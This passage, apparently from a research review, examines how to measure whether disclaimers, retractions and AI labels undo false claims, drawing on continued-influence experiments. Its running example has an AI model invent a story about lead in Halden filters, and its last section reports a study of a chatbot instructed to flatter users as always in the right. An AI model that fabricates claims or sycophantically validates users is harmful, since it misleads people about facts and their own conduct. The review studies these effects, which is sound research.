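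Connor Desai and Reimers ran this comparison in two pairs of experiments, randomly assigning people to a format in each pair. Each experiment had three groups. One group read the claim without a correction, and another read the claim with a correction. The third group read a correction that also blamed arson in the first pair, and a correction with no earlier claim in the second.

| Pair | Format | People | Variation in scores explained by group | Did the correction alone reduce reliance? |
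|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Open | 78 | 22% | Yes |
| First | Closed | 75 | 21% | Unclear |
| Second | Open | 157 | 1% | No detectable reduction |
| Second | Closed | 166 | 25% | Yes |

Open and closed questions gave similar results in the first pair but not in the second, where the confidence interval for the explained variation ran from 0 to 5% with open questions and from 14 to 35% with closed ones. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that both formats can detect continued influence online. They found substantial evidence that a correction reduces reliance with closed questions, but only limited evidence with open ones. They used a single story and between 20 and 60 people per group, so their results are weak support for a general rule that closed questions are more sensitive.

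The conclusion about continued influence also needs a qualification, because none of the four experiments had a no-claim arm. Connor Desai and Reimers thought that people who had never read about paint or gas would hardly ever mention them. That is reasonable for typed answers but less convincing for the closed format, where gas cylinders appeared in the options. Someone who knew nothing about the cause might well give such an option a couple of points out of 10.

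The practical differences were clearer. Closed questionnaires took less time (a median of 9 minutes against 11 in the first pair, and 13 against 16 in the second) and needed no coders. In the second pair, many of those who quit did so when they had to type. More than 4% of people in the closed format answered every closed question, then quit when they reached two typed questions at the end.

Connor Desai and Reimers see a case for either open or closed questions. Open questions keep results comparable with the older laboratory work and make it easy to spot careless participants, who type nonsense. Closed questions suit a tight budget but probably need separate attention checks. Connor Desai and Reimers also advise researchers to pilot the questions thoroughly and to warn participants at the start if they will have to type.

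### How the questions can distort the answers

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Disclaimer experiments seem especially prone to it, because anyone who reads "this story is invented" and is then asked to rate the story's truth can see which answer is expected.

Recent evidence on demand effects is fairly reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of those told nothing about it. But the first group gave an average of 35 cents and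 the second gave 32, a difference that could easily be chance. Pooling the three experiments, Woodley and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations. *Demand effects in survey experiments* reports a similar result from studies with more than 12,000 participants, and the review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

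This is somewhat less reassuring for disclaimers, because with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.20 standard deviations is 5 points, as large as the limit in the equivalence test described earlier. Woodley and colleagues also note that their participants may have had settled views on generosity, animal welfare and politics, and that people may be easier to sway on ambiguous matters. Readers are unlikely to have settled views on an unknown water filter, so they may be easier to sway about it.

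The simplest remedy is to show each person one version of the text and mix the questions about lead with others. For researchers who still worry that readers are giving the answers they think are wanted, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) describes a method: deliberately tell readers which answers are expected, and measure how far their answers move. Suppose readers of the disclaimed Halden item average 37 when told that the researchers expect high ratings and 33 when told that they expect low ones, while the no-claim arm averages 21 and 19, respectively. If these hints are at least as strong as any accidental ones, the residual effect lies between 12 points (33 − 21) and 18 points (37 − 19).

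A question that mentions the claim might also plant or revive it, as a correction seems to have done in Connor Desai and Reimers's second pair of experiments. The third group first heard of the paint and gas in the message saying that the closet had been empty, yet they blamed paint or gas about as often as people who had read the original claim and its correction.

Asking readers about lead can itself raise their belief in the claim. This matters most in the no-claim arm, where readers first hear of lead from the question, because a rise in belief there makes the residual effect look too small. It is better to ask all the questions that don't mention lead first, and then to ask about lead in a list with other unflattering claims, such as that the filters clog within a month.

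An early question may change later answers in other ways. In four previous experiments on impressions of people, Mickelberg and colleagues had repeatedly asked participants for new ratings as they read, and found no continued influence. They suspected that repeated rating had drawn attention to the retraction because it was the latest information. When they asked only at the end, continued influence appeared in one of three experiments. This is weak evidence that the timing mattered, but asking once, after the whole text, also lets people read more as they normally would. To check for order effects among the final questions, the researcher can put the direct question first for a random quarter of the participants.

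Finally, people can mistake what is plausible for what they read. If readers are asked whether they read that Halden had ignored complaints, some will say yes because companies in such stories usually have. Researchers can correct for this by also asking about a few plausible details that never appeared. If 30% of readers say they read one of those, 40% saying the same of a detail that did appear is poor evidence of memory.

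Memory questions can also pick up beliefs. In the first closed experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers included a multiple-choice question about what had been in the closet before the fire. Of the people who had read an uncorrected report, 86% chose the correct answer for their version, paint and gas. Only about a quarter of those who had read a correction chose the correct answer for theirs, that the closet was empty. The others may have forgotten the correction, or remembered it and not believed it. Asking "What did the last message about the closet say?" would have tested memory alone.

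### Remembering the disclaimer and believing it

Readers can fail to recall a disclaimer, recall it but misunderstand what it covers, or understand it and think it is wrong. Each of these possibilities needs its own question. Researchers should ask these questions after all the questions about the claim, because they remind readers of the disclaimer.

A typed question about the disclaimer gives readers the fewest hints, but they may not realize what the researcher is asking for. Only a little over half of Connor Desai and Reimers's participants reported the correction when prompted. In the laboratory study they were replicating, 95% of participants reported a simple correction and 75% reported a correction that supplied another cause. Connor Desai and Reimers think unclear questions caused most of the shortfall. In unpublished work, they found that labeling the message "Correction:" greatly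 increased how often people mentioned it.

It makes sense to follow the typed question with a list of possible notes to choose from. Some readers will pick the right note by luck, and the claim-alone arm, where readers see no note, shows how many. Suppose 80% of those who saw the note choose "the whole item was invented," compared with 20% of those who saw no note. If k is the share of the first group who remember the note, and the rest guess correctly 20% of the time, then k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.8, so k is 75%.

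Whether readers believe the disclaimer is a separate question from whether they believe the claim. In *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions*, Rich, Van Loon and colleagues told people which of their answers about common misconceptions were wrong, then asked them to rate how much they believed this feedback. For Halden, the equivalent question is "How likely is it that the story was invented?" A reader can answer 95 and still think the filters contain lead, since an invented story may happen to be true.

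### The trouble with selecting readers who accepted the disclaimer

Random assignment makes whole arms comparable. Dropping readers whose answers show that they missed or rejected the disclaimer can undo this, because it removes people from only one arm. The problem remains even though the other readers in that arm seem to be the ones who matter for the third outcome, in which someone accepts the disclaimer and is influenced anyway.

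Suppose half of all readers are wary of companies and, without reading anything, would put their belief in the Halden claim at 35%, while the other half are trusting and would put theirs at 5%. The mean without the claim is then 20%. If reading the disclaimed item raises everyone's belief by 15 points, the wary readers rise to 50% and the trusting readers to 20%, for a mean of 35%. Now suppose 90% of the trusting readers accept the note but only 30% of the wary ones do. Three quarters of the readers who accept it are trusting, so their mean belief is 27.5%. Comparing them with everyone in the no-claim arm gives an effect of 7.5 points, half the true 15.

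The selection can reverse a comparison between two disclaimers. If everyone accepted a bolder note that left the same 15 points of extra belief, the mean among its accepters would be 35. The first note, at 27.5, would look better only because fewer wary readers had accepted it. In other cases, the error could make an effect look too large.

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that selecting participants, or adjusting results, using something the treatment might have affected can bias an experiment by any amount and in either direction. They call this post-treatment bias. Of the 75 experimental articles they examined from three leading political science journals, 35 had selected or adjusted in this way. Selection can also leave too few people. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*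 excluded everyone who answered a question about the scenario wrongly or had not noticed the relevant detail, which left 209 people spread very unevenly over six conditions.

Researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to each arm as the main result, and separately report the share who accepted the disclaimer. If they want to exclude inattentive people, they can test attention before showing the text.

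An analysis of accepters can still show some things. If many people say the story was invented and then give lead as their reason for avoiding the filter, accepting the note is clearly not always enough to stop people using the claim. That is a finding about what these readers do, and it needs no comparison group. (The viewers who accepted the deepfake warning and still relied on the confession are an example.)

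The accepters' answers can also put limits on the note's effect on them. In the Halden example, 60% of readers accepted the note, so about 60% of the no-claim arm would have accepted it too, though nobody knows which ones. Their mean belief would be 30 if they were the 60% with the highest beliefs, and 10 if they were the 60% with the lowest. Since the accepters' mean was 27.5, the effect on them was between –2.5 and 17.5 points, a range that includes both the true value of 15 and zero.

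Measuring readers' wariness before they read would narrow the range. Researchers could then compare wary accepters with wary people in the no-claim arm (50 against 35), and trusting accepters with trusting people in that arm (20 against 5). Both comparisons give the correct 15 points because wariness is the only thing in this example that affects both belief and acceptance, but real readers will also differ in ways nobody has measured.

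Asking about wariness in advance might also put people on guard. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the trade-off between this risk and the bias from asking after the treatment, and cites evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks. A general question about trust in companies, placed among several on other subjects, is a reasonable compromise.

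### A question set for the Halden item

Every arm answers the same eight questions, in this order and without going back.

| | Question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A friend is about to buy a Halden filter. What, if anything, would you tell them?" (typed) | 1 if the answer treats the lead as real, 0.5 if it is doubtful, 0 if it rejects the lead story or doesn't mention it |
| 2 | "I would give a child water from a Halden filter." (agreement, 0–10) | Subtract from 10, then divide by 10 |
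| 3 | "A laboratory test would find Halden filters safe." (agreement, 0–10) | Subtract from 10, then divide by 10 |
| 4 | "Halden owes its customers compensation." (agreement, 0–10) | Divide by 10 |
| 5 | "How likely is each of these to be true?" (0–100; lead and three other claims about Halden, in random order) | The rating for lead is the direct belief score |
| 6 | "Did anything on the page tell you whether the item was true? If so, what?" (typed) | 1 if the answer correctly reports what the page said, otherwise 0 |
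| 7 | "Which of these notes appeared on the page?" (whole item invented; some details invented; may be inaccurate; no note) | Right or wrong, corrected for guessing with the claim-alone arm |
| 8 | "How likely is it that the events in the item were invented?" (0–100) | Belief in the disclaimer |

The inference score is the average of the scores on questions 1 to 4, multiplied by 100. For example, a reader might tell the friend, "I saw something about lead, but it may have been made up," and answer 4, 5 and 2 to the next three questions. The four scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so the inference score is 45. The same reader might put the probability of lead at 10%.

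The two scales measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that the reader is inconsistent. Someone who had never heard of the lead story might score 30 on the inference questions just from ordinary caution about an unfamiliar brand. The researcher should calculate a residual effect for each score and decide before collecting data which is the main result. Answers to questions 6 to 8 describe how readers interpreted the note, and no one is excluded from the averages because of them.

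## Why do denials and retractions fail to undo a claim?

Someone who has read the Halden item may say the story was surely invented and still warn a friend about lead. Psychologists have produced this pattern in experiments for decades, most often with reports of a fictional warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

The experiments that researchers usually cite for the continued influence effect are in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) describes an earlier experiment of the same design. In that experiment, 64 students at the University of Michigan read a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, with instructions not to turn back. The table gives the messages in the order used in their follow-up, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993).

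| | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8:58 p.m.: an alarm call comes from a stationery warehouse |
| 2 | The fire in the storage hall is already out of control |
| 3 | The night guard raised the alarm after smelling smoke |
| 4 | 4:00 a.m.: the fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet off the hall |
| 5 | Claim: a police investigator has reports of oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet before the fire |
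| 6 | Firefighters report oily smoke, sheets of flame and intense heat |
| 7 | Explosions endangered firefighters |
| 8 | Two firefighters are in the hospital after breathing toxic fumes |
| 9 | Workers put out a small fire on the premises six months ago |
| 10 | The owner, who has insurance, estimates the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 11 | Retraction: the same investigator says that the closet was actually empty |
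| 12 | The hall held paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers |
| 13 | 11:30 a.m.: the fire is out and the hall is a ruin |

Message 5 places paint and gas next to a short circuit, and the next three messages describe smoke, explosions and fumes, as a reader would expect from those materials. No message says that paint and gas fed the fire, so readers had to infer the cause themselves, much as they do with an implicature. Most studies of the effect have instead used claims that state the likely cause outright, according to *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016).

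In the 1992 experiment, one group read the retraction directly after the claim and another read it near the end. A third group of students never saw the claim, because they read in message 5 that the closet had been empty. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts, and ten required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two asked whether the student had noticed any correction or contradiction.

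A coder who did not know which group each student was in counted the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. Students who read the late retraction gave an average of 3.5 such answers, compared with 4.0 for those who read the immediate one and 1.3 for those who never saw the claim. The residual effect was therefore 2.2 answers out of ten for the late retraction and 2.7 for the immediate one. All the students in the late group remembered the retraction, as did 91% of those in the immediate group, and excluding those who forgot it did not change the pattern.

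Surprisingly, students who read the retraction right away relied on the paint just as much. Psychologists had supposed that readers draw conclusions from a claim before its retraction, then fail to correct them all. But these students had few conclusions to correct, because they read the retraction before any mention of the smoke, explosions or fumes. Most likely they used the paint after learning that it had never been there, either to make sense of later messages or when asked for a cause.

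However, the scoring generously counted any mention of the closet that did not call it empty, although nobody had withdrawn the short circuit in its wiring. A student who blamed that wiring may have been reasoning well. The same rule applied to students who never saw the claim, so the generous scoring probably explains only part of the difference.

The 1992 experiment also had no claim-alone arm. Johnson and Seifert added one in the follow-up, where they also tested whether merely mentioning paint makes people think of it when asked about fumes. One group of students read a version in which the closet was empty from the start and the person who raised the alarm managed a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Later, 80% of these students could say what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers involving paint or gas. Students who read the usual claim averaged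 3.88 without a retraction and 3.40 with one. With the shop group as the baseline, the discount rate was about 17%, but the study had only 61 students, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A withdrawn claim apparently keeps its influence when it explains something else in the story.

Across the three groups, 64.5% of students referred to the paint or gas at least once without rejecting it, but only 13% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

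### How large is the effect?

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small, a correlation of –.05, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. It was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

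An earlier meta-analysis, covering nearly 7,000 people, estimated the remaining influence at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, or 19 to 27 points on the same scale. The gap between the two analyses is too wide to be chance, so they presumably averaged rather different kinds of experiment. One clue is that in the earlier analysis, the influence was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the claim. Experiments in which participants explain events, as in the warehouse questionnaire, may therefore find more continued influence than those in which they only rate whether a claim is true.

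Other meta-analyses measure how much belief a correction removes rather than how much it leaves. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of .35 between receiving a correction and rejecting the misinformation, equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. The correlation was .48 for misinformation that researchers had made up, but only .14 for real-world misinformation. A note on an invented Halden story would probably work better in an experiment than the same note would against a rumor people had been hearing for years.

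Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work on false claims about science. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended a meta-analysis that combined studies of debunking, continued influence and several related effects. They were answering L. H. Butler and colleagues, who, as the title indicates, consider corrections effective. Because estimates differ so much, an average from the literature is a poor substitute for measuring the residual effect of the particular text being studied.

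### Forgetting, an unfinished picture, or doubt

Psychologists have three main explanations for why a retraction leaves some influence behind, and all of them could be partly right.

According to the retrieval account, a reader stores both the claim and the retraction. A question about toxic fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, but remembering that the closet was empty takes effort and sometimes fails. In one version, the reader stores the claim with a tag marking it as false, and the retraction fails when the reader recalls the claim without the tag.

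According to the model-updating account, the failure happens earlier, while people are still reading. Readers build a connected mental model of what happened and why. Removing the paint from that model would leave the explosions without a cause, so readers keep it or revise the model only in part. As *Vaccination against misinformation* summarizes the idea, people prefer a coherent but inaccurate model to an accurate but incomplete one.

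The third explanation is that a reader may remember and understand the retraction but not believe it, sometimes with good reason. If the closet was empty, the oily smoke and explosions in a stationery warehouse remain unexplained, so a careful student could reasonably doubt the investigator's second message rather than his first.

Doubt about a retraction explains only part of why the original claim keeps influencing people. Guillory and Geraci found that retractions worked only when they came from a source that people considered trustworthy, whereas the source's expertise made no difference. But researchers have still found substantial continued influence after retractions that participants rated as highly credible. In the experiment in *Vaccination against misinformation*, how far people relied on a false claim depended on how much they believed the claim, not on how much they believed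 its retraction.

The retrieval and model-updating accounts are harder to separate because many findings fit both. If people rely less on an accusation from an unreliable source, they may have given it little weight in their picture of the event, or they may have remembered the source when asked and discounted the accusation then. The accounts make different predictions about people who learn that the source is unreliable only after reading the accusation. If people discount the accusation when questioned, this late information should still reduce their reliance on it, but if they discount it while reading, the information should have little or no effect.

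### The 2026 test of the model-updating account

Hey and colleagues designed their waterworks experiment to address this disagreement. One man accused the drug company, and another later cleared it. Each was described as either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information. Half of the participants read each man's description just before his statement. The other half saw only his name at that point, and read the description after answering the questions about how they understood the event.

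Everyone therefore knew about both sources well before the final test. Participants then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning problems and passages from *The Great Gatsby*. Hey and colleagues wanted a delay long enough for any temporary association between a statement and its source to fade, as described in research on the sleeper effect. Finally, participants rated their agreement with six statements, including one that the company should take responsibility for the incident.

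| Difference in final agreement with the accusation | Described before the statement | Described afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser is a journalist rather than a blogger | about 0.7 SD higher | no detectable difference |
| Retractor is a journalist rather than a blogger | about 0.6 SD lower | no detectable difference |

The model-updating account predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discounting happens only when people answer. The questions asked during reading help explain the result. When participants knew about the accuser in advance, his credibility affected their first picture of the event. Its effect on their final agreement seems to have come entirely through that picture and the later, revised one.

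The account explains less of the retractor's influence. Only about a quarter of the effect of his credibility on the final ratings came through the revised picture. To explain the rest, Hey and colleagues suggest that participants also remembered separately how credible he was, which seems close to the retrieval account. In the same groups, people's first picture of the event predicted their final answers about as well as the revised one did. A retraction may therefore create a second version of events without erasing the first, leaving people able to draw on both when they answer questions.

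The evidence against the retrieval explanation also has a gap. To check that participants had noticed the difference between the sources, Hey and colleagues asked them to rate each man's credibility, but showed them the descriptions again as they did it. The ratings show that people found the journalists more credible than the bloggers, but not that those who had read the descriptions late could still remember, 45 minutes later, which man had made the accusation. Hey and colleagues think forgetting is highly unlikely to explain the result, though they don't rule it out.

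The main experiment shows what makes people rely on a withdrawn claim more or less. But it also had no group that never read the accusation, so it can't measure how much of the claim's effect remains after the withdrawal. All of these findings come from a single story.

People who had only the accuser's name made his accusation part of their impression as firmly as people who knew he was a reliable journalist. This side result may matter more for ordinary reading. If readers generally treat an unknown source like a trusted one, they also trust a claim on a web page with no byline, and a reason for distrust given at the bottom of the page may come too late.

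### Innuendo and negation

Unlike a retraction, a denial may be the first that readers hear of a claim. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments on such cases in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*. They showed people newspaper headlines about unfamiliar political candidates. Some headlines linked a candidate to something disreputable, such as the Mafia, some asked whether there was a link, and some denied it. Others reported something neutral, such as the candidate's arrival in town.

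Headlines that directly accused a candidate left the worst impressions of him, but headlines phrased as questions were almost as damaging. Even a denial left a somewhat worse impression than a neutral headline. However, these were ratings of the candidate, and someone can think less of a man after seeing his name next to the Mafia's without believing that he belongs to it.

According to Mickelberg and colleagues, some studies have found that retracted accusations continue to influence impressions of the accused person, and others have not. They discuss the possibility that a withdrawn allegation continues to have an effect only when it fits with the other things people know about the person. An allegation in a list of unrelated facts about a stranger explains much less of the other information than the paint did in the warehouse messages.

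The wording of a denial may also matter. In their 2004 study of negation, Mayo, Schul and Burnstein compared descriptions that have a ready opposite with descriptions that don't. A person who isn't tidy is messy, but no single familiar word describes a person who isn't adventurous.

When participants read that someone was not tidy, they were quick to judge behavior that fitted a messy person, which suggests that they had replaced the negated idea with its opposite. When they read that someone was not adventurous, they still thought about adventure, with a mental "not" attached, and were more likely to forget the "not" and later remember the person as adventurous. By the same reasoning, a defendant who calls himself innocent should do better than one who says he is not guilty, at least if jurors would otherwise have to think of innocence on their own.

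For Halden, "the water tested clean" should therefore work better than "the filters did not leach lead". But only someone who has tested the water can make the first statement. An assistant that made up the story has no information about the filters, so it can't replace its invented claim with an opposite one.

### Do readers believe first and doubt later?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a more general reason why disclaimers might fail. He argued, following the philosopher Spinoza, that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, although most people suppose that they understand it first and then decide whether to accept it. Rejecting the statement is a second step that takes effort, so a tired or distracted reader may never do it.

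In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues taught people the supposed meanings of words in an unfamiliar language. After each definition, the word "true" or "false" appeared, and on some trials a tone interrupted participants while they were taking this in. Interruptions made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not to remember true ones as false. If people held a statement neutrally until they judged it, interruptions should have produced both errors.

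Later experiments suggest that interruptions make people treat only some kinds of false statements as true. People can apparently reject a statement as they read it if they learn something from its being false, or if it conflicts with what they firmly know. They learn nothing from being told that a made-up definition is false, because the word could still mean anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that were informative even when false (you learn something about a person from the fact that they don't own a phone), and interruptions no longer made people treat false statements as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people quickly reject statements that conflict with what they firmly know, even when they are not trying to judge them.

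The Halden note resembles the conditions in which Gilbert found his effect, because readers know nothing about the brand and learn nothing new about its filters when they're told the story is invented. But his thesis can't fully explain continued influence, because the warehouse students read at their own pace and nearly all of them could report the correction afterwards.

### Can a denial plant a claim?

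If understanding a claim leaves a trace of acceptance, a denial could create belief in something the reader had never considered. Repeated statements tend to seem truer, so a denial could make the claim familiar enough to feel true once the reader has forgotten the "not". Or the reader may wonder why anyone bothered to deny it, as Gruenfeld and Wyer's participants seem to have done.

Autry and Duarte thought the risk was greatest when a denial was unprompted. Linguists and psychologists call a negation *licensed* when someone has just stated the idea it rejects, or when that idea is a common assumption. "The car was not blue" is licensed if a witness has said that it was blue. Otherwise it is puzzling, and the reader has to think about a blue car to make sense of it. Their experiment used a single story, and the apparent backfire was no longer significant when they repeated the test with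 more varied materials.

Prike and colleagues suspected that those denials had been odd, since a writer who mentions for no reason that a table was not square seems to know something more. They therefore chose denials about the cause of an event that people in a pilot study had not found strange. As described earlier, these denials did not backfire right away, except in some of the answers when the denial was hard to believe. One participant reasoned that if officials were denying that a budget deficit was due to a sports arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena," which is an inference about the officials' motives rather than an effect of familiarity.

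If familiarity with a claim undermined its denial, the effect should appear later, when people have forgotten the denial but still find the claim familiar. In their second experiment, Prike and colleagues tested some participants immediately and others after a week, and analyzed answers from 604 in total. The table gives the differences between conditions as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | Right away | After a week |
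|---|---|---|
| How much the denial reduced reliance in people who had read the claim | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| How much the denial reduced reliance in people who had not | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| How much more people relied on the claim if they had read it before the denial | 0.37 | 0.11 |

After a week, a denial on its own no longer helped, but it did no harm either. The data were about 12 times more likely if the denial had no effect than if it had one. A denial that followed the claim still helped, though less than half as much as it had a week earlier.

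The two groups in the last row are closer together partly because the comparison group, who had never read the false causes, had come to rely on them more. The people who had read them were also relying on them more than before, so the difference of 0.11, which could be chance, doesn't show that the continued influence effect had worn off. People had also forgotten much of the reports, with average scores on a 12-point memory test of 5.5 after a week, compared with 9.6 right away. Prike and colleagues think that many were guessing from what seemed plausible. For example, someone who no longer remembers a report about a delayed flight may guess that ice on the runway was the cause, whether or not the report mentioned ice.

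A denial is therefore unlikely to make people believe a claim just by repeating it. Ullrich Ecker's group found such a backfire effect in the first experiment of a series, but not in two more. A denial could still increase belief by arousing suspicion. Prike and colleagues' false causes were reasonably plausible to begin with, so there was some belief for a denial to remove. Gruenfeld and Wyer found that denials raised belief when people had assumed the claim was false, and few of Wegner's participants can have suspected an unknown politician of working with the Mafia. A headline denying that Halden filters leach lead is more like these last two cases. Prike and colleagues' results are good reason to publish corrections of claims that people might otherwise believe, but they offer less reassurance about denying a charge that nobody had thought of.

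### Which disclaimers work best?

The best-supported way to improve a retraction is to tell readers what happened instead. In the second experiment of their 1993 paper, Johnson and Seifert gave 81 students another version of the warehouse messages. One group read that the closet had been empty and that gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums had been found in the storage hall. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind on a questionnaire that included some extra questions about motives.

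| What students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The claim, then "the closet was empty" and the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| The rags alone | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone had almost no effect. When students were also given the rags as another explanation, the number of answers consistent with paint and gas as the cause fell most of the way to the level of students who had read only about the rags, a discount rate of 77%. Yet only 75% of the students given this explanation remembered the retraction, compared with 95% of those given the retraction alone, which is some evidence against the view that continued influence comes mainly from forgetting the retraction.

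Direct mentions of the paint or gas hardly fell, however, and the discount rate for these mentions was only 7%. The count included mentions in the students' free summaries of the story, where a student might list the paint as part of what the reports had said. The count is probably a poor measure of belief, but it shows that students still remembered the claim after reading the alternative explanation.

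Specific warnings also help. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, told some people in advance, in detail, how withdrawn information continues to affect judgment. These people relied on it less, but still somewhat. A general warning that the media do not always check facts before publishing them worked less well. Combining a specific warning with an alternative explanation reduced reliance more than either did alone.

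Repeating a retraction helps when readers have seen the claim several times but adds nothing when they have seen it only once, according to the research that *Vaccination against misinformation* reviews. The paper's own experiment tested inoculation, which combines a warning with refutations of weak misleading arguments. People who had not been inoculated responded similarly to retractions from more and less reliable sources, while inoculated people relied less on false claims when the retraction came from someone both expert and trustworthy. Inoculation seems to have made people pay attention to who issued the retraction, so it would do little for a reader whose only correction comes from a less reliable source, such as Halden's press office.

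Hey and colleagues' results favor telling readers about a source before they read its claim, but Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals after the fact (a correlation of .38) worked better than forewarnings (.16). This is probably because the two kinds of advance notice differ in content. Hey and colleagues told people something definite about the person making the claim, whereas a forewarning may only put them on guard in general. A rebuttal can also address the claim itself, and the corrections that worked best in Walter and Murphy's analysis appealed to coherence (.55).

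Walter and Tukachinsky likewise found that corrections worked better when they were coherent or came from the source of the original claim. Corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, or when time had passed before the correction. Most of these conditions favor the note on the Halden item, because the same assistant that wrote the story withdraws it four sentences later, after stating it once.

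The effect of detail in a correction is harder to judge. In the earlier meta-analysis, more detailed debunking messages were associated with larger reductions in belief but also, unexpectedly, with greater persistence of the false claim. This may be because researchers wrote their longest corrections for the most convincing claims, or because a long correction keeps readers thinking about the claim.

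The model-updating account suggests one more reason for optimism about the Halden note. "This story is invented" withdraws both the contaminated water and its cause, so readers have no event left to explain. The risk should be greater if the assistant had mixed fact and fiction, for instance by blaming Halden for lead in a real town's water. A note saying that Halden's part was invented would then leave the lead unexplained, and readers might keep blaming the filters. If old pipes were the real cause, the note should say so. An experimenter could test this by putting the same sentences about Halden in a wholly invented story and in a partly true one, then comparing the effects that remain after each note.

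## Do warnings and labels stop AI-made content from influencing people?

Few labels on AI-made content are as definite as "this story is invented." If the Halden item appeared on a website, its label might say only that an AI wrote it, or that AI can make mistakes. Neither label would identify the report of lead as false, so neither should reduce belief as much as the assistant's note. This makes experiments on labels hard to compare. One label may have less effect than another because people ignore it, or because it gives them less reason to change their minds.

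### Labels saying that an AI made the content

An "AI-generated" label is at most weak evidence that a claim is false. It may be no evidence against an argument that readers can judge for themselves, so ignoring the label isn't necessarily a mistake.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people read the same text under different labels. People often responded less favorably when they thought an AI had written it. For example, Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a person, especially an expert. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the word "expert" may have added credibility. Similarly, Zhang and Gosline found that revealing who wrote advertisements raised people's opinion of the human-written ones.

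A lower opinion of the author doesn't always change how people use the text. When Böhm and colleagues told people that an AI had written some advice, people thought the author less competent but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. However, Schneiders and colleagues found that people preferred to act on an AI's legal advice rather than a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which, and that labels removed this preference.

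Most of these studies measured how persuasive or competent something seemed, but Clark and Lewandowsky cite one by Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) that measured belief. In that study, labelling online content as AI-generated lowered people's belief in it but had little effect on whether they said they would engage with it.

### Labels saying that the AI may err or has an interest

Chat assistants usually warn that their answers may contain mistakes. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a warning that Spearing's group published a year earlier. People read a misleading AI-written article. Telling them beforehand that generative AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective. The warning and correction together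 eliminated the influence.

This is the experiment closest to the Halden case. A general warning doesn't tell readers which claim to doubt, but it may make them readier to accept a correction that does. (The Transparency Trap study also used written text, but with no false claim in it.)

Other labels warn about the AI's behavior, such as sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified.

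One group of participants saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one saying that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations.

| | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
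|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | –0.18 | –0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the chatbot | No detectable change | –0.11 | –0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | –0.15 | –0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | –0.05 | –0.08 | –0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the dispute | +0.03 | +0.06 | –0.01 |

The two flattery warnings had statistically significant effects in the first three rows, but no effect in the last two rows was significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them.

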